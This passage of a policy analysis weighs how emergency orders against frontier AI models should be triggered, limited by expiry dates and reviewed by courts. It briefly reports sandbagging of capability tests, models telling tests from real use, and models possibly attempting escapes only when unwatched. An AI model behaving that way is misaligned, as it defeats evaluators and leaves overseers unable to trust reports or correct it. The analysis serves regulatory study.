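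Putting the trigger in a statute makes it harder to change, but may leave it set at the wrong level. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the July text, officials could raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. As methods improve, a company could match a model at the threshold with less computing power, and the law would not apply. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recognises the problem and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

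Capability thresholds give developers a reason to aim for low scores, a practice Leicht calls sandbagging. A vaguer test, such as the judgement of an expert panel, leaves companies unable to plan. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even an honest developer could miss a dangerous capability.

Incident reports are ambiguous for a similar reason. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, notes that escapes might become rarer because models have stopped trying, or because they have learned to try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in either case. A regulator should therefore relax a measure in response to falling reports only if evaluators have also checked that monitoring still catches staged escapes.

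Secret evidence weakens a trigger even when the measurement is sound. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from its report, so the public would have to trust an order based on conclusions it could not check. California's panel offers a partial remedy by requiring evaluators to give state regulators their unredacted findings. The company could then no longer decide what the government sees, though the public would still see less than regulators.

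Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that nobody has specified what evidence would meet standards such as California's "emergency". Some vagueness is unavoidable, since a list of forbidden test scores would soon be out of date. A law could make a published test result automatically trigger an investigation, but leave the decision to stop a model to an official who has to give reasons.

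Leicht also doubts that politicians will pass conditional laws, because they get little credit for a measure that does nothing for a long time. This objection was stronger when he made it in mid-2025, before AI agents had attacked real companies. Wiblin sees indications that incident reporting and kill switches could now attract veto-proof majorities, though he is less sure of this than of support for preventing the theft of AI models.

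### Expiry dates and court review

An automatic end date on an order limits the cost of a false alarm. If a halt costs 5 a year, a 90-day halt costs about 1.2. With L at 100 and r still at 20%, the break-even chance of the rapid case would fall from 25% to about 6%. In practice, a short halt prevents less, so r would be lower and the break-even chance higher than 6%. The halt is worth most if people use the time to fix a known fault.

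The FRONTIER Act's July text limits a provisional order to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. To prevent officials from issuing one short order after another, the text requires materially different facts for a second provisional order against similar activity. The secretary would have to inform Congress within three days, publish every final order and justify any redactions.

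Its provisions for court review are weaker. A company could demand a hearing, where the department would have to show adequate evidence for its order. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. An 18-day suspension like Fable 5's could therefore begin and end before a judge looked at the evidence.

Under California's plan, an order would take effect at once, but the company could immediately ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the danger passed. Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge first. This approach gives the most protection against abuse and would probably be fast enough for a model not yet released. It would work poorly during an attack, when even a few hours' delay may matter.

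The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft also address the risk that a president would use another law to avoid these limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. A company could sue to stop an order that bypassed this procedure. That would include an export letter like the one the Commerce Department sent in June, if the letter relied on that kind of risk.
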